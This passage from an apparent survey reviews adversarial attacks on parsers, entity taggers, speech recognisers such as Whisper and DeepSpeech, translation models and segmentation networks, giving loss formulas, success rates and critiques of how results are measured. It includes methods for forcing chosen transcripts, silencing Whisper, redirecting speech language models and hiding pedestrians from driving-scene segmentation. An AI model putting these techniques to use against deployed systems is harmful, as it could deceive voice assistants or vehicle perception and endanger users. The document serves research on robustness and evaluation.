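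Retraining did little to stop the attack. The share of wrong words fell from 18.3% to 17.0%, and the share of sentences with an error fell from 72% to 70%. With 50 sentences, the second drop is a difference of one sentence, which cannot support the p-value of about 10⁻²¹ that Han and colleagues report for it.

### Searching for each sentence separately

SHARP, the attack that Zhang and colleagues propose, replaces the trained generator with a search. It looks for the sentence that maximises

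F = (s + 2) · similarity in meaning / perplexity

where s is the same comparison with the references. At each step the attack replaces, inserts or deletes one word. New words come from the 50 that RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill gaps, considers most likely in that position. The search begins with many random moves, to avoid settling too early on a mediocre sentence, and gradually changes to keeping only the best candidates. It makes up to 50 edits per sentence.

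The following results are for the biaffine parser. The human figures come from 50 test examples, and "agreed words" are those on which both references gave the same head.

| Attack | Wrong among agreed words | Wrong words, human check | Sentences with an error, human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2.8% | 15.3% | 42% |
| Han and colleagues | 5.6% | 23.8% | 70% |
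| SHARP | 32.4% | 38.4% | 93% |

SHARP is the strongest attack in every column, but the automatic count in the first column exaggerates its lead because SHARP's search selects the same sentences that this measure counts, those on which the references agree and the victim differs. The human check is fairer. In it, SHARP caused about 1.6 times as many wrong words as the attack by Han and colleagues, compared with almost six times in the automatic count. Annotators rated how well SHARP's sentences preserved the original meaning at 3.65 out of 5.

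In attacks on a part-of-speech tagger with a CRF layer, annotators found errors in 10.4% of words after SHARP and 8.1% after the generator.

The search also found patterns that a tester can try by hand. Zhang and colleagues put 100 random full names into the question "What does [name] like?", and the parser made an error every time. Adding "globally" after a percent sign caused an error in about half of 100 sentences.

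As with the generator, retraining helped only slightly. Using about 8,000 SHARP examples for retraining lowered the share of wrong agreed words under a new attack from 32.8% to 28.0%. Retraining on examples from a search that ignored meaning gave the parser a lower attachment score on clean text (94.57%) than retraining on the normal examples (95.53%).

### Restricting the edits to keep the tree

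Zheng and colleagues instead tried to keep the correct tree unchanged, so that they could score the parser against the original annotation. Each replacement had to have the same part of speech as the original word and be one that BERT, another gap-filling language model, suggested. They did not replace words such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions.

Their black-box attack replaces each word in turn with an "unknown" symbol to see which gap hurts the parser most. It then tries substitutes in those positions. The white-box attack uses the parser's margins. With s(h, m) for the score of the correct head h of word m, it lowers

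Σ over m of max( s(h, m) − highest s(j, m) with j ≠ h, −κ )

The head of a word with a large positive margin is hard to change. Once a wrong head outscores the correct one by κ, the word contributes no gradient, so the attack stops optimizing for it. The mask in segmentation attacks serves the same purpose. The attack edits the words where the gradient is largest, replacing each with the substitute whose vector is closest to the point reached by a gradient step.

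When allowed to replace up to 15% of the words, the black-box attack caused new errors in 51% of sentences and lowered the attachment score from 95.5% to 88.7%. The white-box attack caused new errors in 77% of sentences and lowered the score to 80.4%. A parser that also received part-of-speech tags as input was somewhat harder to fool, with new errors in 44% of sentences under the black-box attack and 69% under the white-box attack, probably because the substitutes had to keep the same tags.

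Three annotators judged that the black-box edits preserved the tree in only 75 of 100 sentences, and the white-box edits in 80. If sentences with a changed tree were equally common among successful and failed attacks, the black-box success rate would fall from 51% to about 38%.

Wang and colleagues therefore added stricter filters. Few of BERT's suggestions passed these filters, so the team also took candidates from synonym lists and word vectors. The table shows the results of adding the filters one at a time.

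| Filters | Sentences with new errors | Attachment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of speech | 89% | 72.2% | 326 |
| + similar word vector | 75% | 79.9% | 287 |
| + grammar checker | 71% | 81.5% | 255 |
| + limit on perplexity | 44% | 89.0% | 140 |

The original text has a perplexity of 128. With all four filters, annotators found the tree unchanged in 85% of sentences. The filters removed half of the apparent successes, but some of these may have been valid, because strict filters also discard valid sentences that are unusual.

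Unfamiliar words explain part of the remaining damage. When Wang and colleagues allowed only substitute words that appeared in the parser's training data, the attack's success rate against a parser with standard word vectors fell from 55.3% to 45.5%. Retraining worked better than it had for Han and colleagues. Adding an adversarial version of the whole training set to the original data cut the success rate against a RoBERTa-based parser from 46.1% to 29.5% and hardly changed the attachment score on clean text.

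### Attacks on named entity recognition

Simoncini and Spanakis (2021), in *SeqAttack*, adapted attacks on text classifiers to entity taggers. Their attack maximises an average over the E words that belong to entities:

(1/E) Σ goalᵢ, where goalᵢ = 1 − pᵢ if the tag is correct and 1 if it is wrong

Here pᵢ is the model's confidence in the correct tag. Words outside entities contribute nothing, so the attack gets no credit for making the model tag one of them as an entity. A stricter version also gives no credit for confusing B- and I- tags of the same type.

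One study attacked a fine-tuned BERT tagger on 256 CoNLL-2003 samples, with at most 512 queries per sample. An attack succeeded if the tagger got at least one entity wrong.

| Attack | May edit names | Success rate | Words changed in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, up to five character edits | Yes | 78% | 24% |
| DeepWordBug, up to five character edits | No | 27% | 18% |
| BERT-Attack, word replacement | No | 44% | 22% |
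| CLARE, word replacement and insertion | No | 37% | 70% |
| SCPN, paraphrase | Partly | 18% | 66% |

The most successful attack misspells names, and its errors are the hardest to verify. When a tagger misses a misspelled name, the tagger may have a real weakness, or the new string may no longer be a name. The word-level attacks avoid this ambiguity by leaving names unchanged and rejecting substitutes that are themselves names. After a paraphrase, the software automatically labels every word outside the original entities as a non-entity, so a tester should read the paraphrased sentences before trusting the score.

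Adding 500 misspelled examples to a training set of 5,000 raised the tagger's accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack from 52% to 73%. The attack still caused at least one error in 84% of samples, compared with 89% before.

*RockNER* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) replaces each name with another real name, drawn from the same detailed category in the database Wikidata. "Beijing" might become "Bari", since both are big cities. For people, it combines first, middle and last names at random. A second attack changes the context by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with less likely words from BERT. The table gives F1, which combines the share of predicted entities that are correct with the share of true entities that the tagger finds.

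| Tagger | Original text | New names | New context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

New names lowered the taggers' scores far more than new contexts did. Lin and colleagues conclude that the taggers rely on memorised names and use the surrounding words too little. However, they kept only names that the tested taggers got wrong when given the name alone. The scores therefore measure performance on difficult names, and would probably be higher on a random sample of unfamiliar names.

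*Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement* (Jin, Vinzamuri et al.) criticizes existing methods for often producing examples that differ in meaning from the original. Such differences matter less for named-entity recognition than for sentiment analysis, because replacing "Beijing" with "Bari" changes the meaning of a sentence but not its tags.

### How an edit reaches other words

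In one example from Simoncini and Spanakis, replacing "standings" with "ranking" makes the tagger miss the entity "Super G", even though the edit does not change those words.

The encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors, computes each vector from the whole sentence, so one new word can change the scores at every position. Zheng and colleagues tested this effect in a parser by replacing up to three words in one phrase and counting a success only if the parser made an error inside another phrase. The white-box attack succeeded on 40% of eligible sentences, and on 29% when at least one word separated the phrases. In this test any word could serve as a substitute, so the edited phrase might become nonsense.

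The other is a CRF layer, whose decoder chooses the tags together. Its dynamic programming method is the Viterbi algorithm. The table shows the best scores that the algorithm stores in the invented "New York Times" example, before and after the attacker lowers the organisation score of "Times":

| Last tag | New | York | Times, before | Times, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
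| Organisation | 1.5 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |

The value 5, for example, adds the 2 points from "New", 1 for the shared tag and 2 for "York". At the last word, the decoder picks the higher total and follows that sequence back to the start. The attack leaves the first two columns unchanged, but the decoder now starts from "location" and follows a different sequence back, so all three tags change.

This influence has a limit. In the example, each neighbour can shift the balance between the two tags by at most 2 points (1 added for a shared tag and 1 deducted for a different one). If a word's own scores differ by more than 4, changes to the scores of other words cannot alter its tag. The decoder can then solve the text on either side of that word separately, so changes on one side do not affect tags on the other. The limit does not apply to forbidden pairs of tags. If an attack turns "Mark" in "Mark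 Watney" into B-LOC, the CRF can no longer tag "Watney" as I-PER.

This evidence doesn't settle whether a CRF layer makes a tagger more robust. In the RockNER tests, the combined attack lowered the F1 of taggers with a CRF by 37% to 62% in relative terms. The difference is probably due to their encoders, since the two taggers with pretrained encoders lost least. A fair test would train the same encoder with and without a CRF layer and attack each version separately. Wang and colleagues report the closest result for parsers. In their preliminary experiments, scoring several links together had no obvious effect on robustness.

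Large language models can also tag and parse by writing out the answer as text. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports that such models remain vulnerable to perturbed text across a range of traditional language tasks. This finding is general and does not give an error rate for entity recognition or parsing. Because a model's answer may skip or repeat a word, testers should also match the tags to the input words before counting errors.

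### Checking that an alleged error is one

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why this check is necessary. Their attack changed "Buyers stepped in to the futures pit" to "Buyers had stepped in to open futures market". They treat "open" as an adjective, meaning that the buyers entered an open market. The victim model tagged it as a verb, meaning that the buyers intervened to open the market. Zhang and colleagues list this as an error, but the verb reading is at least as natural.

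A tester can check a sample of alleged errors as follows:

1. Write down the annotation rules, including the treatment of "to be" and of misspelled names.
2. Run the victim on the original sentence and set aside any mistake it already made there.
3. Have two people annotate the edited sentence from scratch, without seeing the output of any model.
4. If they disagree, ask a third person whether both readings are acceptable. If so, accept either answer from the victim.
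5. Discard sentences that the annotators cannot understand.
6. Compare the victim with the new annotation, and count errors at the edited words separately from errors elsewhere.

Suppose an attack appears to cause errors in 60 of 100 sentences. Annotators find that the victim model's answer is correct for 12 of the edited sentences and acceptable for another 5. In 8 more, the model made the same mistake before the edit. The attack then has 35 confirmed successes, and the tester should report both the 60 and the 35.

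Reference models can reduce this work when there are thousands of sentences. A tester can sort the sentences with them and have people check a random sample from each group, including the sentences on which the reference models disagree. Leaving those out would remove many of the hardest sentences from the test.

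## Attacking speech recognition and translation

A tagger returns one tag per word, so an attacker knows in advance which scores determine each part of the output. A transcript or translation can have any length, and models handle this in two main ways. Some speech recognisers, trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), output a character or a blank for each short slice of audio, so an attacker has to deal with many possible alignments between a transcript and the recording. Encoder-decoder models generate one word or word piece at a time, each based on the earlier ones, so an early error changes the context of every later word.

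### How CTC handles alignment

A CTC model divides a recording into frames and gives each frame a probability for every character and for a blank, which stands for no character. An alignment is a sequence with one symbol per frame. To turn it into a transcript, the decoder merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. The blank makes double letters possible: "a a" becomes "a", while "a – a" becomes "aa". The probability of a transcript is the sum over all its alignments:

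P(transcript) = Σ over alignments of Π over frames pₜ(symbol at t)

Suppose a recording has three frames and the only letter is "a", with a probability of 0.4 in every frame against 0.6 for the blank. The eight alignments give three transcripts:

| Transcript | Alignments | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "a" | a––, –a–, ––a, aa–, –aa, aaa | 0.688 |
| empty | ––– | 0.216 |
| "aa" | a–a | 0.096 |

A greedy decoder, which takes the best symbol in each frame, returns the empty transcript, while a decoder that adds up the probabilities of each transcript's alignments returns "a". Doing this for every possible transcript is too slow for real recordings, so systems often use beam search, which follows several promising candidates at once.

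Suppose an attacker who wants the output "aa" raises the probability of "a" to 0.51 in the first and third frames and to 0.49 in the second. The greedy decoder outputs "aa". But the probability of "aa" is 0.51³ = 0.13, while that of "a" is 0.74, so a decoder that adds up the probabilities of each output's alignments still returns "a".

### Targeted transcripts

In 2017, Cisse and colleagues could only push a recogniser towards phrases that sounded like the original, and they concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech than on images. Six months later, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made DeepSpeech, a CTC model, output any phrase they chose. For a target transcript t, they solved

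minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, t) subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

Here CTC is the negative log of the target's probability, c balances the two terms, and dB is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the loudest sample. The limit τ caps the loudness of the perturbation relative to the speech. The researchers lowered τ each time the attack succeeded and stopped when they found no further solution.

The attack was tested on 100 recordings, with ten incorrect target transcriptions for each, and it produced an exact match every time. The mean distortion was −31 dB, meaning the perturbation's peak was about 2.8% of the speech's peak. The 95% interval ran from −45 dB (0.6%) to −15 dB (18%).

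Carlini and Wagner attribute their attack's success to a strong iterative search. They computed gradients through the entire system, including the step that converts sound to frequencies, and optimised the whole recording at once, whereas earlier work on hidden voice commands had built its audio frame by frame. A single gradient sign step failed because the loss fell at first but levelled off well before the target appeared. They did not test Houdini's loss with the same search on the same model, so their results do not show how much each change contributed.

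The CTC loss is also inefficient because, like cross-entropy in segmentation, it keeps strengthening characters that are already right. In a second version of the attack, the researchers kept the alignment that the first had found and used a loss that gives no further reward in a frame once the desired character scores highest there. This reduced the distortion, but the attack was reliable only against a greedy decoder, for the reason the three-frame example shows.

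| Task | Mean distortion |
|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen phrase | −31 dB |
| The same, greedy decoder only | −38 dB |
| Music to a chosen phrase | −20 dB |
| Any audio to 50 characters per second, the model's maximum | −18 dB |
| Speech to an empty transcript | below −45 dB |

Removing speech was easier than creating it. Carlini and Wagner suggest that this partly explains why longer recordings are easier to attack, since the attacker can silence unwanted sounds and keep those that nearly match the target.

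### Playing the attack through a loudspeaker

These examples failed when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. Even slight random noise could remove the target phrase. Making the attack withstand such noise added about 10 dB of distortion, and making it withstand MP3 compression added about 15 dB.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, report that people could easily hear earlier targeted perturbations. They hid theirs with auditory masking, in which one sound makes another hard to hear, and still produced every target transcription. They also built perturbations that worked under simulated room distortions, though a simulation is weaker evidence than a test in a real room.

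Attacks that work over the air remain difficult to make inaudible. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, writes that people can typically hear them. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes attacks in the form of music, which listeners may hear without suspecting anything. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) instead changes the speech itself but keeps it intelligible. It alters learned speech features and then resynthesises the audio, and human transcribers had a word error rate of only 5.47% on the attacked recordings.

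An over-the-air test also needs a control with ordinary noise. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) reports tests on Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri with ten clips per method. Success fell with distance. When a rival method got no response, it was usually because noise had drowned out the voice, which random noise of the same loudness might also have done.

### When one wrong word changes the next

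An encoder-decoder model factors the probability of the output into steps:

P(y | x) = Π P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

If an attack turns the first word of "please open the door" into "police", the decoder predicts the next word from a sentence that starts with "police", so "open" becomes less likely even if its sound is unchanged. The usual training loss doesn't measure this effect, because it scores each word as though all the earlier words were correct. This dependence on earlier words is a problem for targeted attacks, because the later words of the target become likely only after the model has output the first ones.

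Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that the first word piece was particularly hard to change when attacking Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, so they doubled its weight in the loss. Their target was a voice command to open a web page, and the attack produced it exactly on 9 to 17 of the 17 recordings, depending on the version of Whisper. They state that they counted only perturbations more than 30 dB below the speech, but the perturbations for the largest model average 26.6 dB below it, so they cannot have applied this rule throughout.

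The table gives word error rates for untargeted PGD on 75 recordings. The white noise has the same energy as the speech, while the adversarial perturbation has one ten-thousandth as much (a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB).

| Model | No noise | White noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
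| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

Whisper small handled white noise far better than SpeechBrain's model, which is similar in size but was trained on much less data. Whisper small was no better under adversarial attack, however, so robustness to random noise is poor evidence of robustness to attacks.

The context also includes markers before the first word, which in Whisper specify the language and the task (transcription or translation). Olivier and Raj made Whisper's language detector choose the wrong language by adding a perturbation 45 dB quieter than the speech. The word error rate of Whisper medium rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which were rare in its training data. It rose less for English and Italian.

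### Silencing Whisper

Whisper stops writing when it outputs an end marker. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, trained a 0.64-second sound that makes this marker the most likely first output:

maximise Π over recordings of P(y₁ = end | sound followed by recording)

To silence a CTC model, an attacker has to make the blank or the space the most likely output in every frame, whereas silencing Whisper requires making the end marker the most likely output only once. An adversarial sound designed to do this, played before LibriSpeech recordings, produced an empty transcript for 97.8% to 99.7% of them, depending on the model. A random sound of the same length had no effect.

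The attack failed mostly on long recordings. Where it failed on Whisper medium, the transcripts averaged 25 words, down from 43 without the attack, and nearly all the errors were deletions. The attack also depended on the task marker. Raina and colleagues had trained the sound for transcription. When they switched Whisper to translation into English, the tiny model still output nothing for at least 94% of recordings in each of four languages, but Whisper medium output nothing for only 10.5% of the French recordings.

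Newer speech language models take a text instruction along with the audio. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) reports that short sounds could silence such models or make them perform a different task, with success rates above 95%.

### Loops, invented sentences and real-time attacks

Recent large recognisers remain vulnerable to white-box attacks. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) attacked public models with perturbations at least 27 dB below the speech. The word error rate of Whisper Large V3 Turbo rose from 13.4% to 128.0% on Polish and from 16.9% to 158.6% on Portuguese. The rate for MMS-1B, a CTC model, rose from 19.8% to 171.0% on Portuguese.

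Whisper and CTC models fail differently. Whisper feeds each output into the next, and it can repeat a phrase over and over or replace the speech with fluent text from its training data. In one example, a Portuguese sentence about a late train became a subtitle credit thanking viewers for watching. A CTC model has no such feedback, and the number of frames limits the length of its transcript. Nafez and colleagues describe its errors as local and attribute word error rates above 100% to words broken into fragments. Fragmentation cannot fully explain these rates, because MMS-1B also had a character error rate of 84.9%, far more than misplaced spaces could cause.

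*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) finds a similar contrast without an attacker. With 30% of the audio masked, repetition loops made up 86% of the words that Whisper-small inserted and under 2% of those from Wav2Vec2, a CTC model. But word-by-word decoding doesn't always cause loops. They made up less than 4% of insertions for Qwen3, which uses a language model as its decoder, but 49% to 57% for Granite-Speech, which compresses the audio more heavily.

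Most of these attacks need the entire recording in advance. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) attacks speech as it is spoken. The system transcribes the first few seconds, has a language model predict the next words, and generates a three-second perturbation from the transcript and the prediction. At 20 dB below the speech, the perturbation raised the word error rate of a Wav2Vec 2.0 model from 2.05% to 35.63%, about three times the effect of the best earlier real-time attack.

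With no delay between listening and attacking, the system also beat PGD, which had access to the full recording and the correct transcript. An attacker with that access could use the same perturbation, so this result mainly suggests that PGD did not find the best attack. Zero delay is also unrealistic, since the system takes about 0.6 seconds to produce its perturbation.

### Reading word error rates above 100%

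In an example from *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), Whisper Large turned a ten-word sentence into unrelated text that ended with the same question three times. The reported word error rate is 250%, but the printed output has 24 words, two of which match the original, which gives 22 errors, a rate of 220%. Counting each of the three question marks as an extra word gives 250%. Testers should therefore remove punctuation before scoring.

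A higher word error rate doesn't always mean a more harmful output. An empty transcript scores 100%, and so does the subtitle credit that replaced the sentence about the train, although a reader could mistake the credit for a real transcript. Fragmented words can score higher and still be partly readable. In an example from Nafez and colleagues, a CTC model turned "zbiory byty obfite" into "z biory ble o bfte". Five errors over three words give a word error rate of 167%, but the character error rate is only 33%.

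Loops also distort averages. If 99 recordings of equal length have an error rate of 10% and the transcript of one more loops until its rate reaches 5,000%, the average is about 60%. A tester should also report the median, and list substitutions, deletions and insertions separately. The average also depends on how it is calculated. The 35.63% for the real-time attack pools the words of all recordings, while the average of the rates for each sentence is 49.6%. The gap is probably due to short recordings, since a three-second perturbation covers a larger share of them.

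### Choosing words in a translation

Translation models also produce one word at a time, but their input is text, so editing it can change what the correct translation is. Attackers often have a narrower goal than making the whole translation worse. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes attacks that remove one word from the translation, such as "not", or replace it with another. General quality scores can fail to reflect this damage. BLEU, the usual one, measures how many short word sequences two texts share, so a long translation that lacks only "not" still scores well.

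Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, studied two other goals. The first is a translation that shares no word with the original one. With zₜ(y) for the score of word y at position t, and sₜ for the original word there, the attack lowers

Σ over t of max( zₜ(sₜ) − highest zₜ(y) with y ≠ sₜ, −κ )

This has the same form, and the same cut-off κ, as the margin loss for parsers. The second goal is a translation that contains a chosen keyword k anywhere:

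min over t of max( highest zₜ(y) with y ≠ k − zₜ(k), −κ )

If the keyword's score trails the leading word's by 3, 0.5 and 4 points at three positions, the attack works on the second position, where the gap is smallest. With several keywords, it adds up their losses and excludes any position where one of them already has the highest score.

Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on 500 English sentences, averaging 11.5 words, and a model that translates into German.

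| Goal | Success rate | Input words changed |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 |

These figures overstate how well the attack works. The attack rewrote almost half of an average sentence to insert three keywords. "No overlap" means only that no position holds the same word as before, so moving a word by one place counts as removing it. In one of the paper's examples, "Wasser" (water) appears in both translations.

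The edits can also change the input's meaning so that the keyword is correct in the output. In a summarization test, the attack got "police arrest" into the summary by adding "detectives" and "apprehended" to a text about food shortages. Cheng and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to check whether the edits preserved meaning. Its output changed for only 2.2% of the texts, but an edited text can keep its sentiment while describing a different event.

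Seq2Sick concludes that sequence models are more robust than image classifiers because text cannot change by small amounts and the number of possible outputs is almost infinite. The speech results support only the first reason. DeepSpeech also has an enormous number of possible outputs, but its audio input can change by small amounts, and Carlini and Wagner made it produce every transcript they chose.

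*Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures how often an attack's edits invalidate its result. On English-to-Chinese news, Seq2Sick got its keyword into the translations of 59.2% of sentences. In 44.2% of these successes, the keyword correctly translated an English word that the attack had added. Excluding these cases lowers the success rate to about 33%.

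A stricter test picks a word in the source sentence that the attacker may not edit. An attack succeeds if the edited sentence remains fluent and the output contains none of the word's translations from a bilingual dictionary. The attack introduced with this test succeeded on 82.8% of examples against an older recurrent network and 72.9% against a Transformer, compared with 57.7% and 47.2% for Seq2Sick adapted to the same goal. The dictionary can still miss a correct paraphrase, so a bilingual reader should check a sample of the alleged errors.

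## Perturbations that are universal, transferred or confined to a patch

Most of the segmentation attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image, use the network's own gradients and can change any pixel. Few real attackers can do all of this. An attacker who puts up a poster beside a road must choose the pattern in advance, controls only a small part of the camera's view and may know nothing about the network.

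### One pattern for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern Ξ that the attacker adds to every image. Metzen and colleagues compute it with a targeted sign attack that averages the gradient over m training images before each step:

Ξ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = clip( Ξ⁽ⁿ⁾ − α · sign( (1/m) Σ ∇ₓ L(xₖ + Ξ⁽ⁿ⁾, tₖ) ) )

Here tₖ is the target map for image k, and clip projects onto the budget ε. Like the masked losses, this loss drops finished pixels, here those predicted as their target label with confidence above 75%.

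Metzen and colleagues ran a 60-step attack against FCN-8s, an early segmentation network, on Cityscapes images. In one test, all 2,975 training images had the same target, a segmentation map of a street scene unrelated to the input images. In the other, the target for each image was the network's own prediction with the pedestrians removed. The table shows the results on images that the attack had not used.

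| Budget ε | Pixels matching the fixed scene | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

The 60.9% in the first row overstates the attack's success, since segmentation maps of two unrelated street scenes already agree on many pixels. The 91.0% at ε = 10 is much harder to explain by this overlap. The perturbation contains faint outlines of the target scene, and given only the perturbation as input, the network outputs something close to that scene. Metzen and colleagues suggest that networks learn to tolerate changes in contrast, which would let a faint structure override a strong one.

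Hiding pedestrians is harder because the pattern has to work wherever they stand. With equal weight on every pixel, the attack hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels. Metzen and colleagues then gave pedestrian pixels almost all the weight (ω = 0.9999), which raised the share hidden to 92% but lowered the share of other pixels that kept their predicted class from 96% to 86%. They also built the pattern by repeating a 512 by 512 pixel tile, which leaves fewer values to fit and reduces overfitting to the training images.

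Perturbations computed separately for each image achieved both aims almost perfectly. Most of the universal perturbation's unwanted changes were in the background, where it altered one label in seven. Metzen and colleagues concede that a person looking closely at the output would probably become suspicious.

The patterns also worked without retraining on CamVid, another collection of driving scenes. One made 78% of pixels match the fixed scene, and the other hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels while keeping the predictions for 79.6% of the rest. An attacker may not need training images. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports that GD-UAP, a method that uses no data, is also effective against segmentation networks.

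### Why perturbations fail on other networks

An attacker without access to the target network can compute a perturbation on a similar one, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers. When Metzen and colleagues added their fixed-scene pattern to PSPNet's input, the network's IoU fell from 75.8% to 8.8%. However, the IoU between PSPNet's output and the attacker's chosen scene was only 9.5%, so the pattern disrupted the segmentation without producing the chosen scene. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that patterns computed on different segmentation networks look different and produce very different outputs for the same image.

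In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why transfer often fails. A network can use context to correct a disturbed label, for example by recognising a motorcycle from its rider. Different networks also rely on different parts of an image, so a perturbation fitted to the parts the surrogate uses may miss those the target uses.

Their attack hides most of the image from the surrogate. It divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a random square of 32 by 32 pixels in each and blacks out the rest. In a 512 by 512 image, this leaves 6% of the pixels. The attack makes five such copies in each iteration and raises the sum of their losses:

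L = Σ over j of CE( f((x + δ) ⊙ mⱼ), y )

CE is the cross-entropy, f is the surrogate, and the mask mⱼ is 1 inside the kept squares and 0 elsewhere. The perturbation therefore cannot depend on one particular arrangement of objects.

The next table compares SegTrans with PGD and two attacks designed to transfer better. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also follows earlier gradients. EBAD, from *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023), combines several surrogates. The single-network attacks used an FCN as the surrogate, and all attacks targeted DeepLabV3+ with a budget of 8/255. The typical change is the root mean square change on the 0 to 255 scale, calculated from the image quality scores that Song, Zhou and colleagues report.

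| Attack | mIoU left, Pascal VOC | mIoU left, Cityscapes | Typical change | Images per second, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 64.1% | 0 | – |
| PGD | 37.7% | 19.8% | 3.3 | 2.36 |
| MI-FGSM | 24.5% | 13.6% | 6.3 | 2.41 |
| EBAD | 25.7% | 10.3% | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| SegTrans | 13.0% | 3.5% | 7.5 | 1.93 |

Across 12 combinations of surrogate, target and dataset, SegTrans lowered mIoU by an average of 8.55 percentage points more than EBAD did. The paper calls the drop in mIoU an "attack success rate", although it is not a share of successful attacks. SegTrans processed about twice as many images per second as EBAD. It was 18% slower than PGD on Pascal VOC and 23% slower on Cityscapes according to the paper's own timings, although the paper describes its speed as within 6% of PGD's.

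The perturbation sizes make it unclear how much the masking contributes. All four attacks had a limit of 8, but SegTrans used nearly all of it, while PGD and EBAD used less than half. MI-FGSM, which has no masking, also made large changes and did far more damage than PGD. A fair comparison would give PGD larger steps or more of them, until its perturbations were as large as those of SegTrans.

Attacks seem to transfer better when the surrogate and target share a backbone, the part of a network that extracts features from the image, though Song, Zhou and colleagues write that the choice of surrogate makes little difference. In their tests with an FCN surrogate built on MobileNet, the attack reduced PSPNet's mIoU on Pascal VOC to 0.9% when PSPNet also used MobileNet, 28.4% when it used ResNet50 and 42.6% when it used ResNet101. An attacker who can guess the backbone therefore has a large advantage.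 All the networks tested were convolutional, so the results provide little evidence about transfer to transformers.

### Querying the target for labels

An attacker can send images to an online service and learn from the labels it returns. *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Shan and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual label-only attack on classifiers works poorly on segmentation models. That attack starts with a heavily distorted image that the classifier gets wrong, then reduces the distortion while keeping the label wrong. In segmentation, each reduction lets some pixels return to their correct labels, so the attack becomes less effective as the perturbation shrinks.

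Their alternative, the Discrete Linear Attack, adds or subtracts the full budget in stripes along entire rows or columns of the image. It uses the first fifth of its queries to try random stripe patterns and keeps the most damaging one. It then flips the signs in smaller and smaller blocks and keeps each flip that lowers the mIoU. The next table shows the mIoU left on 150 Cityscapes images after 50 queries per image at a budget of 8/255. Bandits is an earlier attack that estimates gradients from queries.

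| Attack | PSPNet | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| Random noise in small steps | 48.8% | 58.6% |
| Random noise at full budget | 33.6% | 41.7% |
| Bandits | 20.8% | 39.4% |
| Discrete Linear Attack | 2.1% | 18.1% |

The search seems to contribute little. SegFormer's mIoU had fallen to 18.9% after 10 queries, only two of which tried random stripe patterns, and 200 queries lowered it only to 17.8%. The networks apparently perform badly under strong stripes of almost any kind, so random stripes are worth trying before a more elaborate attack. The stripes did less damage on the more varied images of ADE20K, where SegFormer's mIoU fell from 43.7% to 28.9%.

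The paper defines the attack's goal by comparing the output with the correct labels. A real attacker would usually have to use the service's output on the clean image instead, as Song, Go and colleagues (2026) do in *SegPAR*. Their attack limits the number of changed pixels, not the size of each change, and sets every colour channel of a chosen pixel to 0 or 255. A learning agent chooses pixels separately within each class region the network predicts. It gains a point for every label that becomes wrong and loses one for every label that returns to its original value.

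SegPAR lowered PSPNet's mIoU on 100 Cityscapes images from 79.3% to 5.7% by changing 3.5% of the pixels, using at most 1,000 queries per image. That is about 74,000 pixels in a full-size image, so a person would probably see the specks. The attack was less effective against two transformers, lowering SegFormer's mIoU from 80.2% to 34.1% and SETR's from 78.0% to 48.1%.

### Changing labels from a distance

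An attacker who controls only part of a scene can still change labels elsewhere if the network connects the two areas. The receptive field of a label is the part of the image that can influence it. Ten layers of 3 by 3 filters, for example, give each label a receptive field 21 pixels wide. Later designs enlarge the receptive field to improve accuracy. PSPNet averages features over large regions, up to the whole image. PSANet and DANet use attention, which lets each position draw on features from every other position.

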